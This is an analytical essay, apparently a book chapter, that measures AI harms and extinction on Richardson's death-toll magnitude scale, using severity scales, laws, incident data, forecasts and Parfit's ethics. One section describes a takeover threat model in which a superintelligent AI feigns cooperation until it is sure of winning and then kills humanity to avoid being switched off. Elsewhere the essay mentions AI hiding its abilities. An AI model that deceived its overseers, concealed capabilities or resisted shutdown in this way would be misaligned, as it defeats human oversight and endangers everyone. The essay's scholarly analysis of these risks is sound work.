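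## Placing AI harms on the magnitude scale

Definitions of a "catastrophic" AI event range from about 50 people killed or seriously injured to half a billion deaths, a difference of seven magnitudes. Several published severity scales for AI define their levels partly by death tolls, so we can compare them on Richardson's axis. Actual AI incidents are much harder to place, because most have killed nobody and people disagree about which deaths to attribute to AI.

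### Two severity scales for AI

Nuclear and aerospace engineers estimate the risk of an accident by breaking it into steps and judging how likely and how harmful each outcome is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to AI systems. Assessors write scenarios in which a system causes harm, then give each one a likelihood and one of six severity levels. The levels start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths.

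These numbers come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The calculation starts from the eighth number, 21, and multiplies by the next one at each step:

- 21, rounded to 20
- 21 × 34 = 714, rounded to 700
- 714 × 55 = 39,270, rounded to 40,000
- 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030, rounded to 3.5 million
- 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320, rounded to 500 million

Each Fibonacci number in this range is about 1.62 times the one before. The logarithm of 1.62 is 0.21, so each level is about 0.2 magnitudes wider than the one below. The next product would be 117 billion deaths, 14 times the world population, so the top level ends at the ceiling instead.

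Wisakanto and colleagues chose widening levels because harm from AI can cascade through society, from a local incident to a global one. Even if harm does spread this way, that doesn't explain why the levels should widen at this particular rate. Widening levels also lose detail among the largest disasters. An AI-designed disease that killed 4 million people would get the same level as one that killed 400 million.

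*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a coarser, five-level scale to survey 272 experts. The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The two lowest levels involve no deaths, so they can't be placed on Richardson's scale.

| Scale | Level | Deaths | Magnitude | Width |
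|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisakanto and colleagues | 1, Marginal but non-trivial | 1 to 19 | 0 to 1.30 | 1.30 |
| | 2, Tragic | 20 to 699 | 1.30 to 2.85 | 1.54 |
| | 3, Severe | 700 to 39,999 | 2.85 to 4.60 | 1.76 |
| | 4, Devastating | 40,000 to just under 3.5 million | 4.60 to 6.54 | 1.94 |
| | 5, Extreme | 3.5 million to just under 500 million | 6.54 to 8.70 | 2.15 |
| | 6, Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | 8.70 to 9.92 | 1.22 |
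| Saeri and colleagues | 1 and 2, Negligible and Minor | None | None | None |
| | 3, Substantial | 1 to 99 | 0 to 2.00 | 2.00 |
| | 4, Severe | 100 to 1 million | 2.00 to 6.00 | 4.00 |
| | 5, Catastrophic | More than 1 million | 6.00 to 9.92 | 3.92 |

The same word means different things on the two scales. An accident that kills 200 people is "severe" for Saeri and colleagues but only "tragic" for Wisakanto and colleagues. The Delphi scale also has a range of 1 to 99 "casualties" rather than deaths, so some experts may have included the injured.

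Deaths are only one way to reach a level on either scale. Wisakanto and colleagues list Brexit as an example of level 4, next to the Iraq War. They mostly treat one death as equivalent to $10 million in damage, though two entries look like typing errors. Level 4 starts at 40,000 deaths or $40 billion, but at $10 million per death the second figure would be $400 billion. Level 5 starts at 15,000 people out of work for a year, far fewer than the 12 million at level 4.

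The Delphi scale implies a much lower dollar value per death. A financial loss of $100 billion and a million deaths both count as catastrophic, which works out at $100,000 per death. At $10 million per death, the same loss would correspond to 10,000 deaths, or magnitude 4 instead of 6.

### What a 10% chance of catastrophe means

Saeri and colleagues ran their survey from September to November 2025. For each AI risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels to show how much harm they expected over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new AI safety measures, and once assuming that they would adopt cost-effective ones.

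Without new measures, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, and 21.0% for people using AI in weapons and cyberattacks. With cost-effective measures, both fell to about 12%. Three other risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 remained at 5% or more.

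These probabilities include catastrophes that don't kill a million people, so they can't be read as probabilities of a million deaths. The panel gave an 18% chance of catastrophe from AI concentrating power in a few hands, but on this scale a permanent authoritarian regime is catastrophic even if it kills nobody. A $100 billion loss also counts, and is much easier to imagine within five years than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, and that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

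Even if every answer had referred only to deaths, the top level, which runs from just over a million deaths to 8.3 billion, would be too wide to show much about the risk of extinction. If death tolls above a million followed a power law with an exponent of 1.5, close to that for wars, about 1% of these catastrophes would kill at least 99% of humanity. A 21.5% chance of catastrophe would then include about a 0.2% chance of a loss that large. The experts' answers are also compatible with every catastrophe killing everyone, in which case the chance of extinction would be the full 21.5%.

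Raising the threshold seems to make a large difference. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, one of them for a catastrophe with at least 800 million deaths, a threshold 2.9 magnitudes higher. But part of the gap must come from differences in who answered. They also acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people worried about AI may be more likely to volunteer for such surveys.

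Adding the 18 probabilities together would also be a mistake, because the risks overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The panel never estimated the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. It would be 85% if the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance.

### Thresholds in laws and company policies

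Laws on AI use much lower thresholds. Under the EU AI Act, an incident can be "serious" if it causes a single death or serious harm to one person's health. An incident can also qualify if it causes serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, addresses larger events. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, and later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

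AI companies have set their thresholds higher still. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used similar figures to describe catastrophic risks.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divide losses of control over AI into three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm but falls short of a national emergency. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

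| Threshold | People | Magnitude if all die |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incident | 1 | 0 |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50, including seriously injured | 1.71 |
| RAISE Act as first passed | 100, including seriously injured | 2.00 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic policies | Thousands; OpenAI includes gravely injured | About 3.3 and above |
| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophic | More than 1 million | 6.00 |
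| Wisakanto and colleagues, globally catastrophic | 500 million | 8.70 |
| Stix and colleagues, strict loss of control | Everyone | 9.92 |

Some of these differences make sense. A regulator who wants to learn from accidents needs to hear about the first death, while a company deciding whether to withhold a model may care more about mass casualties. The magnitudes for the laws are upper limits, because an incident that seriously injures 60 people and kills none exceeds California's threshold but has no magnitude.

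Stix and colleagues also consider persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm once it has started, which a death toll doesn't measure. If two AI systems have each killed 1,000 people by the end of a week, but engineers have switched off the first and can't stop the second, the second emergency is clearly worse.

The phrase "in a single incident" matters for AI because one model can have hundreds of millions of users. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reporting rules detect harms that are small individually but large in total. One of its cases was psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI had reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. There is no single incident to report, and the figure doesn't show that the chatbot caused these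 risk factors.

Suppose a chatbot contributed to one suicide a week for ten years. Each death would have magnitude 0 and fall far below a threshold of 50 people, but the 520 deaths together would have magnitude 2.72. Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that share a root cause, as EU rules already require for computer failures at financial firms. The total would then depend on the period and on what counts as the same cause, much as the size of a long war depends on where historians divide it.

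For harms that never stop, Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring the rate of harm and raising an alarm when it changes abnormally. Banks already monitor fraud losses this way. This seems better than inventing start and end dates for the harm, but it produces a rate rather than an event with a magnitude.

Reporting rules based on deaths also apply too late for some dangers. If someone steals a powerful model, or a model helps a user work on a biological weapon, the developer may know about it long before anyone dies, or may never learn whether anyone did. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers report such events immediately. They compare this with the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

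### The incidents on record

Most recorded AI incidents have killed nobody. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which held 1,498 incidents in June 2026. The largest group, with 567 incidents, involved malicious actors, and 243 involved discrimination or toxic content. The tracker rates each incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and environmental.

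These ratings can't replace death tolls, because a rating of 4 is worse than a rating of 2 but nobody can say whether it is twice or a thousand times as bad. Giudici and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how unevenly incidents are spread across the ratings, and they suggest that the most concentrated categories may deserve closer attention. Environmental harm ranks highest because incidents rarely do serious environmental damage, so its ratings are concentrated at the bottom of the scale. In a list of death tolls, high concentration would mean that a few events caused most of the deaths, as the world wars did in Richardson's catalogue.

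Severity labels can fit deaths badly, as they do for self-driving cars. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 75 incidents from 2014 to 2025 in the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports. Under the severity labels they used, 33 incidents were "negligible", 39 "minor", three "substantial" and none "severe", so the two lowest classes held 96% of the incidents.

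At least two well-known crashes in this period were fatal. A driver died in 2016 while using Tesla's Autopilot, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Neither was labelled severe or substantial. One of the three incidents labelled substantial was a set of allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its software. Abraham and colleagues explain that the field they used was a rating of national-security impact, which seems to reflect regulatory or social effects rather than injuries. On Richardson's scale, both crashes have magnitude 0.

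The number of recorded incidents is no more reliable than the labels. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision, so Abraham and colleagues could check the database against those reports. From 2019 onwards, the state received up to 22 reports a month, while the database never recorded more than four incidents in a month. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match.

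The two counts moved in opposite directions when the company Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023. Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, while the database showed a rise in incidents because news coverage had surged. Estimates of how common small AI accidents are would therefore reflect journalists' interest as much as the accidents if they relied on the database.

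Growing use of AI also makes incident counts harder to interpret. Between late 2020 and late 2024, self-driving cars covered 23.4 million miles in California, and the database recorded 39 incidents. The monthly count stayed roughly flat while the number of incidents per million miles appeared to fall, though the fall wasn't statistically significant. For most other uses of AI, nobody has a figure comparable to miles driven, so a rise in incidents could mean that AI is becoming more dangerous or just more common.

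### Which deaths are AI's?

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 189 and 157 people. The crashes have magnitudes of 2.28 and 2.20, and their combined toll of 346 has a magnitude of 2.54. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading led an automatic control system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

MCAS followed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data, so many people would not call it AI. But the MIT tracker covers "algorithmic" and "automated" systems as well as AI. One entry, almost certainly for the 737 MAX, describes a 2018 case that harmed airline passengers and crew and is rated 4 for direct physical harm. Even people who count MCAS as AI may disagree about how much of the harm to attribute to it. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including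 Boeing's design, maintenance errors and the crew's response.

The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, raises almost the opposite problem. It killed about 120 children in February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, for a magnitude of about 2.1. The US military was using Palantir's targeting system Maven, which undoubtedly contains AI and reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time, but it is much less clear that the AI caused the deaths.

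Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

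One test is whether the deaths would have happened without the AI. People working from the same outdated intelligence might have chosen the same target. But Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and a slower process might have left time for someone to notice the school. Both arguments are plausible, and outsiders can't settle the question without the investigation's findings.

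The answer also depends on general rules about what to count, which are separate from the facts of either case. If every automated system counts, the two crashes and the strike add up to about 466 deaths, or magnitude 2.67. Counting only systems that learn from data removes the two 737 MAX crashes, and excluding cases in which a human made the final decision removes the Minab strike. Applying both rules leaves no deaths, so no magnitude can be calculated.

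Abraham and colleagues included Tesla's incidents in their statistical analysis of self-driving cars, but removed them from a later part of the same paper, on what a panel of experts could infer, because a human driver was supposed to be supervising. The fatal crash of 2016 therefore counts only in the statistical analysis.

Counts of AI harms can leave out military deaths entirely. Gomez and colleagues tested their procedure on ten cases, including one of military AI targeting, which they excluded as out of scope because the procedure follows the exemptions in existing law. The EU AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the US federal government. Richardson would have counted the Minab deaths, but as part of the war's total.

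Richardson's scale can be useful even when a death toll is wrong by a factor of three, but it can't settle whether to attribute 346 deaths or none to AI. Splitting the blame doesn't work well either. Assigning AI a tenth of the responsibility for 120 deaths would give 12 deaths and a magnitude of 1.08, a precise figure based on an arbitrary fraction. It would be clearer to record each event's full death toll and state separately what the AI did and how confident investigators are that it mattered.

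### Does the scale reveal a continuum?

Under a yes-or-no definition of catastrophe, such as California's casualty threshold, an incident that kills 51 people is in the same group as one that kills a billion. On the magnitude scale, they are at 1.71 and 9.00. The scale covers every death toll from one person to the whole population, so people who worry about self-driving cars and people who worry about extinction can at least describe their concerns in the same units.

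That is a real advantage, but the scale has a place for an AI disaster that kills 100,000 people whether or not one could plausibly happen. To claim that AI harms form a continuum, one would need evidence that events of intermediate size happen, or at least that the causes of small events can also produce larger ones.

The record of deadly AI events is far too short to show how deaths are distributed across magnitudes. An illustrative power-law fit above 100 deaths, using the standard formula on the two 737 MAX crashes and the Minab strike (189, 157 and about 120 deaths), gives an exponent of 3.4 with a standard error of 1.4. One standard error below that estimate, at 2.0, every magnitude would contribute equally many deaths. One standard error above, at about 4.7, each magnitude would contribute only about one five-hundredth as many deaths as the one below it. Clauset and colleagues suggest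 having at least 50 events for such a fit, and these three hardly belong in the same dataset.

Borrowing the exponent from wars or terrorist attacks wouldn't solve the problem. An AI-assisted attack might resemble other terrorist attacks, and an AI failure in a power grid might resemble other industrial accidents. But a system that deliberately works against human control has no precedent, so there is no obvious exponent to use for it.

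### Will the deaths come at the extremes or in the middle?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for the top of the scale in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at almost every mental task, will kill everyone if anyone builds it with anything like current methods. Developers train AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so they can't be sure what goals a system will end up with. Whatever those goals are, a system could pursue them better with more resources and without people who might switch it off.

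On this view, there is little reason to expect a medium-sized disaster first. A system able to plan would foresee that people might shut it down after a failed attack, so it would cooperate until it was confident of winning. Once it attacked, it would have no reason to stop after killing a tenth or half of humanity, because the survivors could still interfere or build a rival system. On the magnitude scale, deaths from AI systems turning against people would stay near the bottom for years and then jump to 9.92.

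The argument is strongest if a single system goes from too weak to attack to too strong to stop. It is weaker if many systems improve gradually. A less capable system might misjudge its chances, attack too early and kill a million people before losing. People can also use AI to cause disasters of any size, and most attackers have limited aims. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this and still be right, since their claim is about what happens if people build superintelligence, not about earlier AI accidents.

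The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that catastrophe could also arrive gradually. She contrasts a "decisive" path, such as a sudden takeover, with an "accumulative" one in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock. Manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption could each be manageable alone, but each could make the others worse. For example, people who no longer trust official information will cope badly with an attack on their power grid.

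The main strength of this view is that it assumes little. It doesn't require any AI system to be superintelligent or hostile, and early versions of several of the harms are already visible. Its last step is the weakest, because societies often adapt to new technologies or repair the damage, and it is hard to show how weakened institutions would lead to billions of deaths rather than a poorer and less free world.

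Many of Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms, such as lost trust, surveillance and unemployment, have no magnitude unless they kill people. If they eventually caused a collapse, the record of deaths could look much like the one Yudkowsky and Soares expect, with years of small numbers followed by an enormous one. To tell the two explanations apart in advance, researchers would need evidence besides death counts, such as whether institutions were recovering more slowly from each shock or whether AI systems were hiding their abilities.

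Saeri and colleagues found that their expert panel gave substantial probability to the middle levels as well as to catastrophe, which doesn't fit a prediction of extremes alone. But the survey looked only five years ahead, and because its "severe" level covers four magnitudes, the answers don't show where in the middle the experts expected the harm to fall.

The most plausible distribution of AI harms is probably a mixture. Accidents, attacks and military uses of AI could follow a curve in which larger events are rarer, as with other disasters, while an AI takeover could add a separate peak at or near the ceiling. If so, a series of AI disasters with 1,000 to a million deaths each would help researchers fit the curve, but they would learn little from it about the height of the peak.

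## The gap between near-total and total loss

An event that killed 99% of the world's 8.3 billion people would have magnitude 9.915 on Richardson's scale, and one that killed everyone would have magnitude 9.919. The 99% event would leave 83 million survivors, about the population of Germany, who might rebuild. Some philosophers think extinction is far worse than any near-total loss because it rules out rebuilding, yet the two are almost impossible to tell apart on a graph of magnitudes.

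### How much the logarithm shrinks the last 1%

Killing everyone means 100/99 times as many deaths as killing 99% of people, so the two events are log₁₀(100/99), or 0.0044, apart on the scale. Accidents that kill 990 and 1,000 people are the same distance apart, though they differ by only ten deaths. The last 1% of humanity is 83 million people, more than died in the Second World War.

On a linear axis one metre long, the last 1% of humanity takes up one centimetre. On a logarithmic axis of the same length, running from one death to 8.3 billion, it takes up 0.44 millimetres. The step looks small on both axes, but it is about 23 times smaller on the logarithmic one.

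Rounding to one decimal place can remove the gap, because every toll above 7.1 billion then has magnitude 9.9. With Richardson's margin of half a magnitude, if the estimate is that 99% of people were killed, the true toll could be anywhere from 2.6 billion deaths to extinction.

This is a problem only if extinction destroys something besides the people who die. If each death counts the same and nothing else matters, losing the last 1% of people is 1/99 as bad as losing the first 99%, and the linear axis shows the two losses in the right proportion.

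### Parfit's three outcomes

The best-known argument that something else does matter comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. At the end of his book, Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares three outcomes:

- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population
- a nuclear war that kills 100%

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills 100%. Everyone can agree that these run from best to worst, but he asked which of the two steps between them is greater. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was "very much greater", though he expected most people to choose the step from peace to 99%.

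His reason was how long civilisation could last. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If civilisation lasted that long and its whole history were compressed into a day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second. The survivors of a war that killed 99% of people might eventually resume this history, which would end if the war killed everyone.

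Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would count the lost happiness of all the people who would never be born. Others care little about total happiness but value the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, and they would expect the greatest achievements to lie in the future. Their version of the argument holds even without an enormous future population, as long as there are enough people to continue these pursuits.

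According to doc.surf's *Human extinction*, the astronomer Carl Sagan had made a similar complaint in 1983, just after scientists described nuclear winter. He argued that measuring extinction only by those who die "conceals its full impact".

If future lives count equally with present ones, the future doesn't have to be very long for Parfit to be right. The step from peace to 99% is a loss of 8.22 billion lives. The step from 99% to 100% is a loss of another 83 million lives, plus all the descendants those people would have had, so it is greater if those descendants would number more than about 8.13 billion. At today's birth rate, 83 million people have about 1.3 million children a year. Even if their population never grew, they would have 8.13 billion descendants within about 6,000 years.

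That comparison is slightly unfair, because the people killed in the 99% war would have had descendants too. But if the population recovers, the shortfall in births is temporary. A 1,000-year recovery would take up about a millionth of a billion-year future.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that humanity could have at least 10¹⁶ future lives, a figure he calls conservative. Adding these lives to the death toll would give extinction a magnitude of 16, about six above the ceiling.

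### Three replies

One reply is that only people who exist, or will exist anyway, can be harmed. Nobody suffers from not being born, so the descendants the survivors would have had are not victims. On this view, going from peace to 99% of people dead is 99 times as bad as going from 99% to 100%, apart from what living people lose when the children, work and traditions they care about have no future.

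In a recorded talk, Parfit used the non-identity problem to argue against principles of this kind. Suppose a society chooses a cheap policy that will later make life much worse and kill many people. The more expensive policy would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so the victims would never have existed under it. The cheap policy is therefore worse for nobody, and the principles imply that it can't be wrong. Parfit called this clearly false. He held that the effects are just as bad as if they had made particular people worse off, though he admitted that not everyone agrees.

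The argument gives a strong reason not to ignore the suffering of future people, but it doesn't show that an empty future is a loss. Someone can consistently think it wrong to create a world in which people live badly, whoever they are, and see nothing wrong with a world in which nobody lives. So at least a narrower form of this reply withstands Parfit's objection.

Someone could also accept that future lives count but doubt that they would be good. If they contained more suffering than happiness, a utilitarian would have no reason to regret losing them. This can't be ruled out, and a long future would leave time for atrocities larger than any so far. The doubt is less of a problem for Parfit's second group, because scientific and artistic achievements could be valuable even in an unhappy world.

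The third reply is based on Parfit's own values, but adds that a 99% loss might itself lead to extinction or permanent decline, with some probability q. If the future is so valuable that present deaths hardly affect the total, the step from peace to 99% loses an expected share q of that value, and the step from 99% to 100% loses the remaining 1 − q. Parfit's ranking then holds only if q is below one half. If q is 10%, the second step is nine times as bad as the first. If q is 1%, it is 99 times as bad, although the first step kills 99 times as many people.

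So people who share Parfit's values but disagree with him about recovery should also disagree with him about the size of the gap. If q were 90%, most of the harm would already have happened by the time the first 99% died.

### What people say when asked

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about what most people believe. They replaced his wars with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, 80% of people dying, and everyone dying. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

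The researchers randomly gave participants different versions of the question. One replaced people with zebras. In another, the catastrophe left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children instead of killing them. A third included a reminder that humanity could recover from an 80% loss and go on to a long future. In the "utopia" version, humanity would recover and live for a very long time in a world better "in every conceivable way". The table shows the share who thought the difference between 80% and 100% was greater.

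| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | Not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the American one 855 and the Oxford one 196. Every version raised the share above its level for the plain question, although the increase for sterility in the American sample was not quite statistically significant.

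Parfit was therefore right that most people disagree with him. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and tend not to think about the long term unless prompted. The effect of the reminder supports this fairly well, though participants told in bold type to consider long-term consequences could also guess which answer the researchers wanted. Another possible explanation for the zebra result is that many people value an animal species more than the individual animals in it, but value individual humans more than the human species.

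The jump from the reminder to utopia is also hard to interpret. The researchers attribute it to the better future, but the utopia text also made recovery certain, while the reminder left it open. That certainty alone should move some people towards Parfit's view, by the reasoning about q above.

He would probably have had even less support with his original figures. Counting only deaths, the step from 0% to 80% is four times as large as the step from 80% to 100%, while the step from 0% to 99% is 99 times as large as the step from 99% to 100%. It is also harder to believe in recovery from a 99% loss than from an 80% loss.

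The answers were very different among 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% found the final step greater without any prompting, and 95% did in the utopia version. In a separate US sample of 183 members of the public, 78% still called extinction bad. The same sample was close to neutral on average (4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7) about whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Many people thus seem unconvinced by this premise, which the utilitarian version of Parfit's argument requires.

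Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found somewhat lower figures in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In two US surveys and one Chinese survey, between 66% and 70% of participants said extinction within 100 years would be bad. Between 21% and 27% said it would be neither good nor bad, an option the earlier survey had not offered. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction would be bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. The loss of progress is close to the concern of Parfit's second group.

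One of their experiments tested whether people adjust their priorities to the size of the stakes. Half of 1,000 Americans first considered a threat to everyone in a city of a million. They said how likely the deaths would have to be before preventing them became society's highest priority. Then they answered the same question about human extinction, which would kill 8,300 times as many people. Thinking about the city first lowered the median probability they required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But it didn't significantly change how they ranked preventing extinction against healthcare, education and other causes.

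### Counting survivors on a logarithmic scale

A scale that counts survivors instead of deaths opens the gap. The simplest version takes the surviving fraction of the population, finds its base-ten logarithm and drops the minus sign:

survivor measure = −log₁₀(survivors / original population)

The negative base-10 logarithm of the surviving fraction equals 1 when 90% of people die, 2 when 99% die and 6 when 99.9999% die, which would leave 8,300 people out of 8.3 billion. Each increase of 1 means a tenth as many survivors. A single survivor gives 9.92. Extinction has no finite value on this measure because zero has no logarithm. Cirillo and Taleb used almost the same quantity, multiplied by a constant, to remove the upper limit that world population places on their war death data.

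The measure widens the gap between near-total and total loss but shrinks the differences between smaller events. A disaster that kills 1% of humanity scores 0.0044, the same distance that Richardson's scale leaves between 99% and 100%. The Second World War, which killed about 3.2% of the world's population, scores 0.014, and a murder's score is indistinguishable from zero, so the measure would be useless for nearly every event in Richardson's catalogue.

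The logarithm of deaths divided by survivors has no upper or lower limit. It is −9.92 for one death, 0 when half of humanity dies, 2.0 at 99%, 6.0 at 99.9999%, and still infinite at extinction. But few readers would find a negative magnitude for a murder easy to interpret, and adding the death tolls of several events would take more work than with Richardson's magnitudes.

Neither measure shows how bad an outcome is. A fall from 8.3 billion people to 830 million is one step on the survivor measure, and so is a fall from 830 to 83. Which fall is worse depends on whether 83 people could recover.

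### Survivor thresholds in forecasts

Forecasters need definitions that someone can check, so some use a number of survivors as a threshold. In 2022, 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were experts. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, the tournament defined a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years and "extinction" as a population below 5,000.

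On Richardson's scale, the two thresholds are one magnitude apart, at 8.92 and 9.92. On the survivor measure, they are at 0.05 and 6.22. A war that left 10,000 people alive worldwide would count only as a catastrophe, as would a war that left seven billion alive.

The table gives median forecasts for disasters caused by AI, with two later sets from 2026.

| Forecasters and threshold | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
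|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 superforecasters, over 10% dead | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| 2022 superforecasters, under 5,000 alive | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| 2022 AI experts, over 10% dead | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| 2022 AI experts, under 5,000 alive | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| 2026 expert panel, over 10% dead | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| 2026 AI models, at least 10% dead | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The 2022 figures are now mainly of historical interest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given probabilities of only 7% to 20% to the results that occurred on three tests of language models. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion hardly moved either side towards the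 other.

For the period to 2100, the superforecasters' chance of extinction from AI was 18% of their chance of an AI catastrophe, and for the AI experts it was 25%. For nuclear war, the superforecasters gave a 4% chance of catastrophe and a 0.074% chance of extinction, a ratio of less than 2%. These are ratios of medians, so individual forecasters may not have held them, but the difference between AI and nuclear war is large. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but only about a fifth as likely to kill nearly everyone.

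Their written arguments help explain it. Sceptics said that millions of people live in remote places, and that killing them would take an AI a lot of effort for little gain. Others replied that an AI might use up resources people need, or make the Earth uninhabitable by changing the environment. Such a change would kill remote survivors without the AI having to look for them. Nothing comparable would keep a nuclear war going once the weapons were gone.

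The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the expert panel's answers from May and June 2026. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median forecast of four leading AI models. The headline question in both papers sets its threshold at a 10% loss, so the answers don't show how much of the risk is extinction risk. The institute's dashboard separately tracks human disempowerment, in which people could lose control of the future without anyone dying.

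An earlier study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, also set a minimum duration. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study in 2023, defined existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse qualified if the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Eleven people worried about AI gave a median probability of 20% by 2100, while eleven sceptics gave 0.12%.

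This definition is much closer to what Parfit cared about, since it depends on whether the loss is permanent, but nobody could confirm a collapse until a million years had passed. The choice of definition also strongly affects how far apart people seem. When the same participants considered the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. The longer period explains some of that convergence, because the sceptics expected change to come later.

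### Extinction as a category

Another solution is to use named categories instead of measurements near the top of the scale. In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) sort disasters into five sizes: a global catastrophe with more than a billion victims, a collapse of civilisation that a small group survives, human extinction, the end of all life on Earth, and the destruction of every civilisation in the visible universe. Colours from white to purple show how probable and urgent each risk is. They place full-scale nuclear war under collapse, synthetic biology under extinction, and AI with the wrong goals one size higher, under the end of all life on Earth.

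Their scale defines near-total and total loss as separate categories, however few deaths lie between them. But they treat the two similarly when choosing colours, partly because the public and policymakers would respond to both in much the same way. Any one person's risk of dying, after all, is 99% in one case and 100% in the other.

Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that defining the worst outcomes as extinction is useful but leaves out some outcomes of interest. *Extinction of the human species* notes that existential risk also includes collapses from which humanity never recovers. People often drop this distinction in public debate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that when people in the AI industry give their "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability of disaster, some mean literal extinction and others include lesser outcomes.

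The next table puts one set of outcomes on each measure, starting from 8.3 billion people.

| Outcome | Magnitude | Survivor measure | 2022 tournament | Turchin and Denkenberger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
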